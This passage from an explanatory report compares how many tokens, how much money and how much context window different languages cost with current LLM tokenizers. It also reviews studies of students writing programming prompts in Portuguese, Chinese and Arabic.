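| Monthly bill in rupees | 56,640 | 89,145 | 102,829 | 283,601 |
| Time to write a reply | 8 seconds | 13 seconds | 15 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Content of a full window, in English tokens | 128,000 | 81,300 | 70,500 | 25,600 |

Waiting time depends mostly on the length of the reply, because a chatbot writes one token at a time and each extra token adds to the wait. Reading extra tokens adds less time. Petrov and colleagues timed RoBERTa, an older model that reads text but doesn't write it, and found that it took about twice as long for Shan as for English, although the Shan text had almost 19 times as many tokens.

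The example overstates the difference for programming, because code stays much the same in every language. If three quarters of the tokens were code, the Marathi bill would be about 1.2 times the English one, or 68,200 rupees instead of 102,829.

The choice of model also affects the cost more than the language does. On Sarvam 105B, a model from an Indian company, the same service costs about 3,600 rupees in English and 5,000 in Marathi. Marathi on Sarvam is cheaper than English on any other model Arimbur and colleagues priced, although they did not compare the quality of the answers.

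### Premiums with current tokenizers

Premiums have fallen since 2023, but unevenly. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) measured seven current tokenizers on professional translations of English news. The table compares some of its results with older ones for GPT-4's tokenizer, from Petrov and colleagues and, for Hindi, Arimbur and colleagues. The older figures come from different sentences, so small changes mean little.

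| Language | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Claude, fifth generation | Gemma 3 | DeepSeek V3 and V4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.60 | 1.36 | 1.45 | 1.41 | 1.55 | 1.56 |
| Spanish | 1.55 | 1.26 | – | 1.23 | 1.43 | 1.45 |
| Chinese | 1.91 | 1.26 | 1.15 | 1.09 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| Arabic | 3.04 | 1.43 | – | 1.52 | 1.70 | 1.66 |
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.61 | – | 1.34 | 2.90 | 4.56 |

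OpenAI's newer tokenizer has about twice as many different tokens as GPT-4's, and its Hindi premium is two thirds lower. Arimbur and colleagues found that the premium fell from 12.48 to 5.01 for Odia but rose from 12.76 to 13.72 for Santali, another Indian language. Khmer's premium was 2.43 with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3 and 14.32 with Mistral's. Chinese needed fewer tokens than French with six of the seven tokenizers.

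The wording of a translation affects these figures too. *Inherited Weights* (2026) measured two independent Brazilian Portuguese translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with the same tokenizer and found premiums of 1.22 and 1.15. Serval and Arimbur's team have each built their own tokenizer, so they have a reason to stress other tokenizers' weaknesses, but anyone can repeat the counts for the public tokenizers.

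The French translations used about 45% more tokens than the English originals. Part of the increase comes from the language itself, since the translations had 18% more characters. The rest comes from Claude's tokenizer, which used 23% more tokens per character (1.18 × 1.23 = 1.45).

Developers can reduce the second factor by changing the tokenizer's training text. Serval trained small tokenizers on different mixtures of English and French. The premium was about 1.8 with no French in the mixture and 1.17 with 25% French. Raising the French share to 75% cut the French token count by only another 2.3% and increased the English count by 3.8%.

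The premium compares two languages on one model, so it doesn't show which model is cheaper. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) lists a September 2026 price of $2 per million input tokens for both Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude's tokenizer split Serval's English news into about 84,000 tokens, while the other tokenizers produced 52,000 to 54,000. If Gemini 3.1 Pro splits text as Gemma 3 does, the French version would take about 75,000 tokens and cost 15 cents to read on Gemini, compared with 17 cents for the English version on Claude.

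### Long conversations and tutoring

The gap can grow in long tasks, because an agent's software often resends the whole history to the model at every step. Google also doubles the input price for Gemini 3.1 Pro when a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens. Serval simulated an agent that adds 5,000 tokens of English text per step, or 7,050 for the same content in French. The French prompt crosses the threshold at step 29 and the English one at step 41. From step 29 to step 40, each French step costs 2.8 times as much as the English one. A 128,000-token window would fill up at step 19 in French and step 26 in English.

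The simulation assumes that everything the agent reads is in French and that the provider gives no discount for repeated text. An agent repairing software reads mostly code and English messages, so its costs would differ much less. The simulation better fits an agent that works through French contracts or manuals.

Programming lessons fall between the two, since they mix explanations with code. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, translated 120 short texts about beginners' Python errors and kept names such as "TypeError" in English. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the average premium was 1.44 in Arabic, 1.56 in Bengali, 1.72 in Hindi, 2.09 in Tamil and 2.37 in Yoruba. Speakers of Bengali and Hindi checked the translations into their languages, but the Arabic, Tamil and Yoruba translations had only a rough check.

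The extra cost is small for a single student. Sending 1,000 of these texts to GPT-4o cost 6 cents more in Arabic than in English, and 18 cents more in Yoruba. The lost context matters more, because a tutor needs the earlier parts of a conversation. Roy and colleagues calculate that a window of 128,000 tokens holds as much Bengali as 82,000 tokens of English, but their average counts a three-word error message as much as a long explanation. The longer texts took 1.50 times as many tokens in Bengali as in English, which raises the equivalent to about 85,000 tokens of English. The ratio was 1.79 for the longer texts written mostly in Bengali script, so the English terms that Bengali programmers use anyway save tokens.

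Schools with poor internet connections may prefer to run an open-weight model on their own computers. They would pay no provider, but Bengali had a premium of about 4.5 with both open-weight tokenizers in the study, Qwen2.5 and Mistral 7B, so students would wait longer for answers and conversations would fill the model's context window sooner. Serval's figures for Hindi suggest that Gemma 3 would suit such a school much better than Qwen3.

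Many Indians type Hindi in Latin letters and mix it with English. Arimbur and colleagues found that Latin spelling cut the number of tokens in Indian-language text by about half to three quarters with GPT-4's tokenizer, but made little difference for most of the languages with GPT-4o's.

### What providers tell their customers

Providers quote the same price per token for every language, so customers have to work out the difference in cost themselves. OpenAI publishes its tokenizers, which makes this easy. Anthropic does not publish Claude's, but it offers a free service that counts the tokens in a text, though it describes the counts as estimates. Serval sent this service 7,991 requests to get the figures for Claude. Roy and colleagues recommend that developers publish token counts by language alongside each model.

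Customers can also find some information about quality on Anthropic's page of scores by language, but those scores are for exam questions and don't measure how well Claude writes programs from requests in Hindi or Yoruba.

Advice to programmers has long favoured English. Python's official style guide recommends that "Python coders from non-English speaking countries" write their comments in English, unless they are sure that only people who speak their language will ever read the code. A model that answers a Turkish request with English comments is therefore following the convention, even if the team that asked would rather have Turkish ones.

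### Students who prompt in their own language

*Breaking the Programming Language Barrier* (Prather, Leinonen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether students could solve programming problems by prompting in their native language. Each student saw what a program should do and wrote a prompt for a model to generate the code. Software tested the code, and students could revise their prompts if the code failed. One problem was to move every letter in a word a given number of places along the alphabet, so that "zoo" and 2 give "bqq".

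The study took place in the first half of 2024 and involved 27 students in Portugal who wrote in Portuguese, 19 in New Zealand, most of whom had Chinese as their main language, and 34 in Saudi Arabia who wrote in Arabic. The table shows how many of the students who attempted each problem solved it, and how many of the prompts written in the native language produced a correct program. Prompts in the last column could include English programming terms.

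| Language | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Successful native-language prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 21 of 22 | 20 of 21 | 18 of 19 | 76 of 428 (18%) |
| Chinese | 12 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 of 4 | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| Arabic | 27 of 42 | 15 of 26 | 12 of 14 | 55 of 1,123 (5%) |

Most students solved the first problem, but those who wrote in Arabic needed many more attempts. They wrote about 21 prompts of all kinds for each problem a student solved, compared with 7 in the Portuguese group and 5 in the Chinese group. The Arabic success rate on the third problem is high partly because only 14 students got that far. The Arabic figures also contain an error, since they list 42 students attempting a problem in a group of 34.

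These results do not show that the model understood Arabic less well, because the groups also differed in other ways. Only the students who prompted in Chinese were postgraduates. The Arabic group generated Java programs, while the other two groups generated Python. Prather and colleagues also removed students who had prompted only in English, so there is no English group for comparison. A beginner's prompt can fail in any language because it leaves out a requirement or the function name that the tests expect. One student who wrote in Chinese noted that the program passed only when the prompt named the function.

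Many students said they could express themselves more easily in their own language but that the model understood English better. One who wrote in Arabic found it "much easier than English" but said the model "didn't understand some Arabic words". Another, used to reading documentation and watching tutorials in English, said prompting in Chinese "felt like I was translating my own thoughts". The Portuguese group reported few such problems. One student thought writing in English as a second language helped, because having to think about grammar made the prompts slower to write but more complete.

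Teachers can also use models to write exercises. Jordan, Ly and Soosai Raj tested this with GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, in *Need a Programming Exercise Generated in Your Native Language?* They asked for beginners' problems with solutions and tests in English, Spanish, Vietnamese and Tamil. Most of the English, Spanish and Vietnamese exercises made sense and had correct solutions, but most of the Tamil ones did not make sense, and their solutions passed the tests much less often. Newer models handle Tamil far better, so this result mainly shows how uneven early tools were.

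### Do models lower the barrier of English?

Programming has long been harder for people who don't read English well, because keywords, error messages and most documentation are in English. Studies that Prather and colleagues review found that students who learn programming in a second language spend more time studying, doubt themselves more and feel embarrassed to ask for help. A model can explain an English error message in Portuguese at any hour and in private. In 2019, the computing education researcher Brett Becker described programming in one's own language as a far-off fantasy. Five years later, most of the students in the three groups did it on at least one problem. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, the strongest models of 2026 did about as well with instructions in the native language as with English ones.

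The opposing view is that models give an advantage to people who already write English. They can choose whichever language works better, use the right technical terms, and read the code and comments that come back. Students in the Chinese group succeeded with 11 of 48 prompts written entirely or partly in English, compared with 6 of 40 written in Chinese, although the difference could be due to chance. Prather and colleagues also cite a study in which students in India liked working in Hindi, Tamil or Marathi, but many still preferred English for its technical precision.

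Translating the request first helps least in low-resource languages, where people need it most. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had models translate English texts into another language and back, and had other models judge how much of the meaning was preserved. On the hardest texts, GPT-5.5 scored 0.92 for French but 0.67 for Kinyarwanda and 0.64 for Quechua. The gap between high- and low-resource languages is narrowing with newer models.

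The two views use different comparisons. Someone who reads little English is probably better off with a model than without one, even if an English speaker gets more from the same model. The evidence that models help is strongest for languages such as Portuguese and weakest for low-resource languages, which have little digital text. The evidence that English speakers get more is mixed for widely used languages, where recent models show small gaps, but stronger for low-resource ones, where models make more mistakes and premiums are often higher.

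In earlier studies cited by Prather and colleagues, students enjoyed learning to program in their native language, but doing so did not seem to improve what they learned.

The World Bank article of August 2026 describes the same imbalance across countries. It warns that models often lack accuracy and nuance in places where information is hard to get by other means, and calls for investment in text in underrepresented languages and in local AI development. It includes no measurements of how well models work in each language or how much people gain from using them.

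None of the studies of students or tokens measure productivity either. Prather and colleagues counted prompts but not the time students spent on them, and the benchmark studies tested models without any programmers. The price of tokens is probably a small part of the total cost, at least for companies. In the chatbot example, a conversation in Marathi costs about half a rupee more than one in English, which is less than a minute of a programmer's time costs almost anywhere.

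The time spent writing and correcting prompts could matter much more, but it is not clear which language would save time. A Turkish speaker may write a request faster in Turkish than in English, then lose that time correcting a misunderstanding. A trial could settle this by giving the same programmers comparable tasks, having them prompt in their own language for some and in English for the others, and timing how long they take to get a program that passes its tests.
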